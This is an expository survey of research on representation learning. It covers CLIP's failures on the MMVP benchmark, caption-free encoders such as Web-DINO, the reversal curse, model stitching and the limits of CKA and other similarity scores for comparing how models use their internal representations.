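*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a benchmark built from 150 pairs of photographs that CLIP confuses. The pairs come from ImageNet and a collection of web images, and each has a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The questions are about differences between the two photographs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both photographs, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

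A second version tests image-text models directly. It has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of visual difference. To solve a pair, the model must match both photographs to the right descriptions. The table gives the number of parameters in each of four models and the percentage of pairs it solved.

| Visual difference | OpenAI CLIP, 0.4 billion | MetaCLIP, 1 billion | DFN, 1 billion | EVA-02, 5 billion |
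|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| State or condition | 20.0 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Quantity | 20.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Position and relations | 13.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Structure | 20.0 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
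| Average | 19.3 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

The creators concluded that larger models and more data helped only with colour and state. Each pair is worth 6.7 points, so many of the differences between models amount to one or two pairs. The larger gaps don't match differences in model size. MetaCLIP and DFN have the same design and number of parameters and differ mainly in how their developers selected the training data, yet DFN scores 14 points higher. DFN also beats EVA-02, which is five times as large. DFN's viewpoint score suggests that better data can help with viewpoint as well as colour and state.

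The training objective may explain why image-text models struggle with orientation, since captions seldom mention which way a dog faces. But MMVP exaggerates the contrast between objectives, because it consists of pairs selected to be hard for one CLIP model and easy for DINOv2. The low scores of the other image-text models are better evidence, because those models played no part in the selection.

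A chatbot's score also depends a lot on what comes after the encoder. LLaVA, which passes CLIP's vectors to a language model, solved 5.5% of the MMVP pairs. (A model can score below the guessing rate because giving the same answer for both photographs always fails the pair.) Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 raised the score only to 13.4%, even though DINOv2's vectors for these pairs are far apart by construction. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, kept CLIP but had a newer language model and more varied training data, and scored 24.7%.

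### The encoder or the way it is read

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, asked whether CLIP's encoder loses visual details or the rest of CLIP fails to use them. They compared CLIP with chatbots that use the same frozen encoder. On a version of MMVP converted into a matching task, CLIP solved 14.0% of pairs and LLaVA-1.5 solved 36.0%. The gap was much wider on What'sUp, a benchmark that tests, for example, whether a model can tell a mug to the left of a plate from one to its right. They then varied the components and got these results on one left-or-right subset.

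| Setup | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9% |
| CLIP, using patch vectors and their positions | 22.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with all patch vectors | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with the class token only | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, converted to a contrastive model | 95.1% |
| The same contrastive model, without a question in the prompt | 0.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

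CLIP compares an image with a text through the class token, a single vector. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors, and it lost its advantage over CLIP without them. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's data didn't help, but Li, Koh and Du kept the vision encoder frozen in that test and didn't train any CLIP model from scratch. Training CLIP on different data from the start might still have helped.

The contrastive version of LLaVA-1.5 compares one vector for the image with one for the text by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. It could tell left from right, which suggests that a contrastive loss doesn't by itself prevent a model from doing so. But it succeeded only when the prompt for the image included the question. CLIP computes one vector per image without the question, so that vector has to serve every question.

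*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three chatbots built on CLIP. CLIP's vectors held information about an image's meaning that the language model could read. When the researchers restricted how much context those vectors could take in, the language model largely compensated. A chatbot's good score is therefore weak evidence that its vision encoder is good.

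### Captions with the colours swapped

CLIP is also weak on word order. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often fails to tell the right caption from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, measured an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.56 on three sets of computer-generated scenes, where guessing gives 0.50.

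They then tested the image encoder and the text encoder separately. For each kind of object, they trained linear probes to identify which of eight colours it had, and tested them on object-colour combinations absent from the probes' training data. On CLEVR, a set of scenes of simple shapes, the probes reached 0.96 for images and 1.00 for text. For comparison, they trained encoders to recognise the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached only 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, so CLIP's vectors do record which colour belongs to which object.

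Both encoders can record which colour goes with which shape and still produce a score that ignores it. Suppose the first entry of each vector records which shapes and colours are present. The image encoder records the pairing of colours with shapes in the second entry, and the text encoder records it in the third. The picture has the vector (1, 1, 0), the right caption (1, 0, 1) and the swapped caption (1, 0, −1), so both captions have an inner product of 1 with the picture. A linear map that moves the third entry of the text vectors to the second position changes the captions to (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and their inner products with the picture become 2 and 0.

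Koishigarina and colleagues trained a map of this kind on frozen CLIP vectors, using swapped captions as extra mismatched examples. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 0.58 to 0.95. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The map made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

In ordinary CLIP training, the mismatched captions come from other images and rarely differ from the correct caption only in word order. A model can do well by matching the set of words, so training does little to align the image and text encoders on which words go together. Koishigarina and colleagues kept the loss contrastive and fixed much of this failure by changing the mismatched examples. The weakness therefore comes from the combination of the loss and the training examples.

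### The same images without captions

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, researchers have to train both kinds of model on the same images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025) did this with 2 billion web images from the dataset behind MetaCLIP. They trained CLIP models on the images with their captions, and other models on the images alone, using DINOv2's method. They call the caption-free models Web-DINO, part of the Web-SSL family.

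Both kinds of encoder ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers froze each encoder, connected it to an 8-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned the language model on the same question-answering data each time. They tested the systems on 16 benchmarks in four equally weighted groups, including one for visual detail that contains MMVP.

| Test | Web-DINO, 1 billion | CLIP, 1 billion | Web-DINO, 7 billion | CLIP, 7 billion |
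|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 benchmarks | 49.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Visual detail | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 |
| MMVP alone | 37.3 | 37.3 | 48.0 | 39.3 |

Web-DINO closed most of the gap on text and charts as it grew, which fits the view that differences between objectives shrink with scale. On visual detail, the two kinds of model started about level and moved apart as they grew. The overall averages end up within a point of each other and show neither trend. The 8.7-point gap on MMVP amounts to only 13 pairs, so some of it could be chance, but the whole group of visual tests moved the same way.

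The weakness on text and charts depends heavily on the data. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO only on images of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection, and repeated them to keep the number of training examples at 2 billion. The score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model of the same size trained on the full collection. When the training data was ImageNet, the overall average stayed at about 46 for every size from 1 to 5 billion parameters.

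A model trained on an image-text objective can also score well on MMVP. SigLIP, trained on 45 billion image-text examples, scored 47.3 on the same test, about the same as the largest Web-DINO. Fan and colleagues' results show that a model can learn most of what these benchmarks require from images alone. But the language model that takes the vectors as input has learned from text and from questions about images, so the results don't show that captions are never needed. Unlike CLIP, Web-DINO can't classify images by name without an added step that connects its vectors to text.

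Researchers have also tried to repair CLIP after training. *GenHancer* (2025) uses a generative model to improve CLIP's vectors, and reports that MetaCLIP's accuracy on MMVP's colour pairs rose from 46.7% to 80.0% (from 7 pairs to 12). *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trained CLIP on image-editing data and long captions, which improved the MMVP score of a chatbot that uses it. Progress with the contrastive loss alone is slower. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports averages of 24.2% and 19.0% for two post-training methods on a large CLIP model, which is no better than guessing.

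### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known failure attributed to next-token prediction is the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" from text may be unable to produce A when asked about B. Suppose the training text contains an invented fact, "Mira Voss designed the Tarn Bridge". With $A$ for the name and $B$ for the rest of the sentence, next-token training raises

$$\log p(A,B) = \log p(A) + \log p(B\mid A)$$

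The question "Who designed the Tarn Bridge?" requires $p(A\mid B)$ instead. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(A\mid B) = \frac{p(A)\,p(B\mid A)}{\sum_{A'} p(A')\,p(B\mid A')}$$

Accurate values for $p(A)$ and $p(B\mid A)$ therefore determine the right answer. To compute it, the model would have to add up probabilities over every possible name, which a single pass through a network is unlikely to do. The model could instead use a direct association from the bridge to the name, but the sentence doesn't train one, because the name comes first and the model never has to predict it from the bridge.

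Training data can hide the problem or produce a similar failure. Texts about a famous bridge name the bridge and its designer in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately. If a model fails on an obscure bridge, its training text may have contained only one order. Invented facts make a cleaner test because the researcher controls the order.

Masked prediction can train both directions from one sentence, since it sometimes hides the name and sometimes the bridge. At a low masking rate, though, it rarely hides all of a name that spans several tokens. If training hides each token with probability 0.15, as in BERT, it hides all of a three-token name only about 0.3% of the time (0.15³). When it hides only part of the name, the model can fill in the rest from the visible part without using the bridge.

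Diffusion language models practise predicting the whole name much more often. If the share of hidden text is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, training hides all three of its tokens in a quarter of cases ($\int_0^1 t^3\,dt$). By this reasoning, a lightly masked model could also have trouble with reversed facts, and a diffusion model should have less. The trouble would come from which parts of a text a model practises predicting from which other parts, and left-to-right order is only one case of this.

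A next-token model that learned to go from a designer's name to the Tarn Bridge, but not the reverse, can partly work around the gap when it answers. It can list possible designers and check how likely "designed the Tarn Bridge" is to follow each name. This works only if the right name is on the list. It also doesn't change the model's vector for the bridge, so it wouldn't help a search that compares vectors.

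Text prediction can also make a model sensitive to how probable the right answer is as text, even in tasks where this should be irrelevant. The title of *Embers of Autoregression* refers to such traces of next-token training. Suppose a model has to decode a sentence written in a simple letter code, and the code favours the right sentence over a slightly different one by 100 to 1. If both are equally probable as English, the model will almost always choose the right one. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as probable as English, the combined odds favour it by 10 to 1.

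A better model might read the code with odds of 10,000 to 1 and get this sentence right, but it would still fail on sentences that are rare enough. Masked language models share this weakness because they minimise the same kind of log loss over words. Models trained to reason also learn from rewards for correct answers, which should weaken the effect because a rare correct answer gets the same reward as a common one. But this training starts from a next-token model, so it may not remove the effect entirely.

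### Masked image models and their readers

MAE does well after fine-tuning but trails when researchers train a linear probe on its frozen vectors. To find where the gap opens, Shekhar and colleagues classified images by their 20 nearest neighbours after each of MAE's 12 blocks. MAE began to fall behind MoCo-V3, a contrastive model, after the third block. In the last layers, the gap was smaller when they used the average of the patch vectors instead of the class token.

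MAE's loss is computed on the predicted patches and gives the class token no task of its own, while MoCo-V3 and DINO are trained to match images through that token. Part of MAE's measured weakness therefore comes from taking its representation from the class token, which its objective never trained to summarise the image.

Using a more flexible model to read the representations removes much of the gap. Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders, called Web-MAE, on the same 2 billion images as Web-DINO and tested both through the same language model, which can use all the patch vectors. At 1 billion parameters, Web-MAE averaged 49.2 and Web-DINO 49.0. At 5 billion, Web-MAE averaged 51.5 and Web-DINO 52.8. Web-MAE was better at text and charts at every size, as one might expect, since its training requires it to restore the exact pixels of letters.

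It didn't improve on everything. Its MMVP score rose only from 36.7 at 1 billion parameters to 38.0 at 5 billion, while Web-DINO's rose from 37.3 to 44.7. The two kinds of model were similar in size and trained on the same images without captions, so the difference comes from the training method, though some of it may be chance. DINOv2 was also used to select the MMVP pairs, which may favour models trained by its method.

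Weak linear-probe results also occur outside masked pixel prediction. In Fan and colleagues' tests of existing models, I-JEPA, which predicts representations instead of pixels, reached 68.8% on ImageNet, while an MAE model of the same design reached 76.6%. This counts against the idea that predicting representations automatically makes them easier to read with a linear probe. The comparison is not equal, though, because MAE had processed more than twice as many training examples, all from the version of ImageNet that the probe uses.

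### A preference for what doesn't change

Joint-embedding prediction rewards features that are easy to predict, and the easiest are those that stay the same. In the analysis by Klindt and colleagues, encoding a variable with correlation $\rho$ between two views adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the loss, so a variable that never changes adds nothing. Between two frames of a robot video, the gripper moves but the wallpaper stays the same. If the representation has room for only one, the loss is lower when it encodes the wallpaper.

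A rule against collapse may not make a model represent what happens in a video. Such rules usually require the vectors to vary across a batch of training examples, and wallpaper varies from one video to the next. A model could satisfy both parts of the loss by encoding only which room each video shows.

Predicting further ahead strengthens the preference. Suppose the gripper's position has a correlation of 0.95 from one frame to the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every frame. After ten frames it is about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰), and tracking the gripper adds 0.80 to the loss instead of 0.10, while the wallpaper still adds nothing.

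This bias depends on the rest of the setup. A predictor that also receives the robot's commands can anticipate most of the gripper's movement, which removes most of the penalty for recording it. Developers could also require the vectors to vary within each video, which recording unchanging wallpaper would not achieve. The camera often moves in ordinary footage, so few patterns are perfectly fixed. The V-JEPA models, for example, evidently keep information about moving objects.

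A preference for slow features can also be useful. Whether a room contains a dog changes more slowly than the pixels of the dog's fur, so a model that favours slow features will tend to represent the dog. But the loss rewards slow features whether or not they matter.

### How a high score can hide a gap

Two models can differ on all these cases and still have a high similarity score. Neighbour overlap is an average over inputs, so disagreement on a few inputs hardly changes it.

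Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs includes ten pairs of mirror images, so that 20 photographs have a twin facing the other way. Model X ignores direction and places each twin first among its partner's ten nearest neighbours. Model Y separates left from right so strongly that the twin drops out of the ten and another photograph takes its place. The two models agree about everything else. Each of the 20 photographs then shares nine neighbours out of ten, and the other 980 share all ten:

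$$\frac{980\times 1 + 20\times 0.9}{1000} = 0.998$$

Yet on a test of which way the dog faces in each twin, model Y could solve all ten pairs and model X none. If Y separated the twins less, each could stay among the other's ten nearest neighbours. The overlap could then be exactly 1, even though a probe could still recover which way the dog faces from Y's vectors.

CKA can hide the same difference. Suppose two models share ten independent directions with a variance of 1 each, and one model has an eleventh direction with a variance of 0.2 that records which way an object faces. Their CKA is $\sqrt{10/10.04}$, which is also about 0.998. The eleventh direction accounts for only about 2% of the second model's variance, but a linear probe could read the object's orientation from it perfectly.

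Adding more inputs doesn't solve this if the mix stays the same, because the share of affected photographs doesn't change. A larger collection adds closer neighbours to the comparison, as in the tests by Koepke and colleagues, but the average still doesn't show which distinctions the models disagree about.

The MMVP benchmark contains 150 image pairs selected because CLIP and DINOv2 treat them very differently. Selecting pairs this way finds blind spots that an average would hide, but it can't estimate how common they are, because it keeps only the extreme cases. The pairs come from collections with an enormous number of possible pairs, and the two models may agree on most of them. A study that reported the full spread of overlaps across inputs, along with the lowest-scoring inputs, would show both how often two models disagree and what they disagree about.

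## Whether similar representations are used in the same way

A model's early layers turn an input into a vector, and its later layers turn that vector into an answer. Similarity scores compare only the vectors, so two models can score as similar even if their later layers use those vectors differently.

### The same vectors, different answers

Suppose two language models read a sentence and answer whether the place it mentions is open. At a middle layer, both represent each sentence by the same two numbers, the first for the place and the second for whether the sentence contains a negation.

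| Sentence | Vector in both models | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open | (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| The museum is not open | (0, 1) | no | yes |
| The bakery is open | (5, 0) | yes | yes |
| The bakery is not open | (5, 1) | no | yes |

Neighbour overlap, RSA and CKA are all exactly 1 at this layer because the two models' vectors are identical. A linear probe could detect negation in both models. But model A's later layers answer "no" when the second number in the vector is high, while model B's don't use that number. If only 5 in 100 test sentences contained "not", model B would still be right 95% of the time, so accuracy would hardly reveal the difference either.

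The difference does appear closer to the output, where model A's vectors separate the two answers and model B's don't. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference in behavior comes entirely from the final classification layer. A study that reports only the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers can miss the layer where the models differ.

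A more theoretical approach compares what two sets of vectors make possible. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations, $R$ and $S$, functionally similar for a task if neither adds anything to what the other reveals about the right answer $T$:

$$I(T;S\mid R)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(T;R\mid S)=0$$

Here $I(T;S\mid R)$ is the information about $T$ that someone who already has $R$ would gain from $S$. They prove that two representations with the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The converse is false, because two models can both identify dogs even if one discards the background and the other keeps it. By this definition, the vectors of models A and B are functionally similar for any question about the sentences. But the definition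 covers what suitable later layers could extract, and model B's own later layers don't extract the negation.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* directly compares how similar models' representations are before and after the models settle on an answer. The researchers gave 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to test whether the results held for larger models. They took each model's vector at the last token of the prompt and averaged linear CKA over the 91 pairs of smaller models.

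To separate the stages, the researchers looked for the first layer at which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but compute their answers differently.

This pattern matches the museum example, but it could have other causes. The last layers prepare a token from the model's own vocabulary, and the models' vocabularies differ, so some of the drop may come from the form of the output. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in a separate analysis and doesn't explain how that fits with 0.274.

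The researchers then sorted the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that ten or more solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, 0.645 against 0.584. The gap in CKA was about the same when they included the two largest models. It was wider in four models that had not yet gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

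If models become alike by representing the world correctly, their representations should be most similar on the problems they get right. Only mathematics followed that pattern, with a similarity (CKA) of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this after seeing the result. Similarity was higher on hard problems for science (by 0.110) and misconceptions (by 0.084), and the difference in the same direction was negligible for everyday situations (0.007).

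The researchers attribute the agreement on hard problems to attention. Six models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value. An evenly spread average of the prompt would look much the same in any model. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't intervene on attention to test the explanation.

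### What the CKA scores leave out

The paper doesn't report calibrating CKA against shuffled pairs. Its permutation tests check whether hard and easy problems differ, not how high CKA would be for unrelated models. By Shi and colleagues' formula for the chance level, shuffled pairs would score roughly 0.25 on the 201 hard problems and 0.06 on all 800 if each model's vectors vary along about 50 directions.

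This may partly explain why CKA is between 0.83 and 0.90 within the groups of about 200 problems but averages only 0.612 for the same trained models on all 800. The two analyses may also use different layers. The hard and easy groups are almost the same size, so size alone can't explain the gap between them, but the number of directions could differ. Neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of at most 0.05 here, shows the same gap, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the CKA values.

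The researchers also compared untrained versions of the 14 networks, with random parameters. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained networks, and their neighbour overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435. Chance overlap is close to 0.01 with 800 problems, so correcting for chance wouldn't remove this similarity.

Random networks probably have similar representations because they all process the input in a similar way. An untrained transformer mixes the tokens of a prompt without favouring the important ones, so prompts that share words and layout get similar vectors whatever the parameters. The researchers attribute the similarity to the shared architecture, but the shared prompts must contribute too, since problems from one benchmark have the same format.

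They conclude that training pushes models apart, but they go too far in calling this the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies. Huh and colleagues claim that strong models are more alike than weak ones, and both claims can hold if similarity falls early in training and rises again as models become capable. Measuring the same models throughout training would settle whether it does. The result does show that a raw similarity score of 0.6 between two language models can't be attributed to what they learned, because they would have scored higher before training.

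The study doesn't vary the objective. All 16 models learned by next-token prediction before instruction tuning, and so did the four models tested without instruction tuning. If the CKA of 0.27 between their late layers is accurate, it gives a baseline for comparing objectives. A masked model and a next-token model with the same late-layer score would differ no more, by this measure, than two next-token models do.

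### Information that a model may not use

The same researchers tested whether shared information affects the models' answers. They trained a probe on one model's vectors to predict whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed from each model's vectors the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, and 5.5% changed on a larger set of problems that most models solved.

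They read this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. The test is weak, because the probe beat simple guessing by only three points and may have found the wrong directions. The test also targeted the wrong kind of information. A model needs to represent the answer to a question in order to give it, but information about whether that answer is likely to be right may only reflect how hard the question is, so removing it needn't change anything.

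The method suits the question better than a similarity score does. In the museum example, changing the second number from 0 to 1 flips model A's answer but does not change model B's, even though a probe finds the number in both models. This kind of experiment needs directions that matter to the task, such as negation.

### Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another

Model stitching tests whether one model's later layers can work with another model's vectors. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it as an alternative to CKA. They freeze both models, place a small trainable layer $s$ between them, and train only that layer. The result is the stitching penalty,

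$$\min_{s}\,\mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $r$ is the early part of the other model, $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of model A after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on A's task. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing A's first layers costs at most that much accuracy.

Adding 1,000 random numbers to every vector of one model lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can ignore them. The stitching penalty also depends on which model supplies the early layers, so it can show that one model's layers improve another. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000.

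A powerful enough stitch could learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues used a convolution that applies the same linear map at every position in the image. As a check, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. This suggests that an untrained network's vectors are of little use to a trained network, even though untrained networks may resemble one another.

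The main evidence on different objectives comes from stitching the early layers of ResNet-50s trained without labels, by methods such as SimCLR and DINO, to the later layers of a supervised ResNet-50. The error rose by at most about 5 points at any depth. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the CKA between a SimCLR network and a supervised one ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Grigg and colleagues similarly found that the two kinds of network differ in geometry in their last layers, while the classes stay easy to decode.

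Success at the last layer adds little to that finding, since only a classifier remains above the stitch and the test is nearly the same as training a linear probe. The middle layers are a more informative test, because several of the supervised network's layers still have to process the label-free network's vectors. The experiment includes no masked image model, and it covers only stitches from a label-free network into a supervised one.

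A stitched model's accuracy can depend heavily on which model supplies the earlier layers and which supplies the later ones. Almudévar and Ortega suggest stitching in both directions, dividing each stitched model's accuracy by that of the model that supplies its later layers, and keeping the lower ratio. With Li and colleagues' predictors on the Wall task, DINOv2 and SigLIP get similar ratios in the two directions, 0.71 and 0.72. DINOv2 followed by MAE gets 0.75, but MAE followed by DINOv2 gets 0.02, so this pair scores 0.02.

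Stitching two models together successfully in both directions still doesn't establish that they use their vectors in the same way. In the museum example, model B's early layers followed by model A's later layers answer all four questions correctly. Model A's early layers followed by model B's later layers answer two correctly, the same number as model B alone. The penalty is zero in both directions, yet the models disagree on half the sentences.

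### Stitching a bird to a photograph

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two models represent different things. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit from 0 to 9 had its own background colour. One network had learned to classify by shape alone and another by colour alone. On images where shape and colour both gave the answer, the colour network's early layers stitched to the shape network's later layers beat the shape network at every depth they tested.

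Information about shape could have leaked through the colour network, so the researchers removed the digits. They stitched a network that had only seen colours to one that recognised digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares. It reached 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. They also replaced the early layers with random numbers, generated by adding noise to a random centre for each class. When these were stitched into an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was nearly 97% or higher at all but the two earliest positions. A photograph network stitched into a birdsong classifier reached 88.4%, above the birdsong network's own 78.0% on birdsong.

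The researchers think the stitches worked because the vectors formed well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten linearly independent points to any ten targets, so it can move ten clusters to where a classifier expects its ten classes, whatever the clusters' origin. When the researchers added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell. They reject the idea that the vectors for photographs, birdsong and random noise reflect a shared representation of reality.

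In these extreme cases, unlike in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the stitch learned a different task from the one the later layers were trained for. Smith and colleagues changed the task to rule out leaked information. The experiment with both colour and shape is closer to normal practice and supports a narrower criticism. Bansal and colleagues' result shows that label-free networks separate the ImageNet classes in a form that a supervised network can use, but it can't show that both kinds of network recognise a dog from the same features.

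Failed stitches are also hard to interpret, because the vectors may be incompatible or the training may have missed a good map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading successes to the method not accounting for which input changes don't affect each model. Its remedy includes training the stitched model to reproduce both the receiving model's output and its activations in the layers after the stitch. Coloured squares might fail this test, since a stitch could get the right label without making the later layers behave as they do for digits.

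### The same picture from two different networks

Two models can also give the same answers but have quite different internal structures. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used networks small enough that every neuron can be drawn. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running it over all positions produces one picture, which is the network's entire behaviour.

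One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site generated variations of the networks that drew them. The researchers converted it into an ordinary layered network. They then took a second network with the same design but random parameters and trained it by gradient descent to output the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

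In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single parameter in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the image.

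Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised structure fractured and entangled, meaning that one fact, such as symmetry, is split into separate pieces (fractured) and that pieces that should be independent affect one another (entangled). They argue that a network like this would have trouble learning to draw other faces. They also looked at the neurons along different axes and found no hidden order.

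The two networks differ in how they were made as well as in their structure, since one was trained on a fixed target and the other was bred by people following whatever interested them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a single fixed objective encourages the disorder, but they don't blame gradient descent in general. They call their domain a toy, and they don't measure the same disorder in a large model or compare pretraining objectives. Their comparison does show that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still differ in internal structure.

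### Whether similarity scores predict behaviour

Researchers can test how well a similarity score works as a proxy for a model's behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a score should respond to changes that affect what a model can do, and not to other changes.

One experiment took the vectors in BERT's last layer and deleted the directions along which they vary least, a few at a time. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from different random starts. The effect of the deletions was measured by how well a linear probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones.

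| Measure | Directions deleted before it detects a change | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Best rotation of one model onto the other | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA, a score based on correlated directions | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing gives 50% on this task, so CKA missed the loss of more than half of what the probe could do above chance. The cause lies in how CKA weights directions. Suppose 23 of BERT's 768 directions have a variance of 1 and the other 745 have a variance of 0.05. Deleting those 745 removes 62% of the total variance, but the CKA between the full and reduced vectors is still

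$$\sqrt{\frac{23}{23+745\times 0.05^2}}\approx 0.96$$

PWCCA detected the deletions sooner but failed the opposite test. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as farther from layer 7 of another BERT, trained from a different random start, than from any other layer of the first BERT. This sensitivity to the random start makes PWCCA a poor guide to differences that matter.

Ding and colleagues then collected 30,480 comparisons across different random starts, layers and numbers of deleted directions. For each score, they computed a rank correlation between how different two representations were by that score and how differently they performed. The rotation-based distance performed well most consistently. Some scores could predict how well a model would handle unfamiliar data from only its vectors for familiar data. On one set of models, no score did better than chance.

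Performance here means the accuracy of a probe or a whole model, which is a rough measure of behaviour because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, therefore also compares similarity scores with differences in the models' output probabilities. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives some theoretical support for a link by bounding the error after stitching using a score from the same family as CKA. High similarity can thus limit the stitching error, but low similarity doesn't rule out a good stitch, as Bansal and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 networks.

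### Understanding as use

People often judge understanding by what someone can do. A person who hears "the museum is not open" and sets off for the museum hasn't understood the sentence, even if they can repeat it perfectly. By this standard, model A understands the negation and model B doesn't, even though they score perfectly on every similarity measure at the shared layer.

Landau and Keren draw on theories of meaning in which content depends partly on use. Because similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem, they recommend identifying which internal states carry the content, what those states cause, and how they contribute to success and failure. For negation, a researcher would find the relevant direction in each model, change it, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

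If representations count as the same only when they are used in the same way, then comparing models trained on different objectives also requires comparing their later layers. Developers often discard those layers after pretraining and attach new ones, so different systems can use the same vectors very differently. For example, by this standard, whether CLIP represented which colour belonged to which shape depends on whether the linear map that Koishigarina and colleagues added counts as part of the model.

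The answer also depends on which uses are compared. Kumar and colleagues' two networks draw the skull equally well, but only one can be altered to open the skull's mouth without ruining the face.
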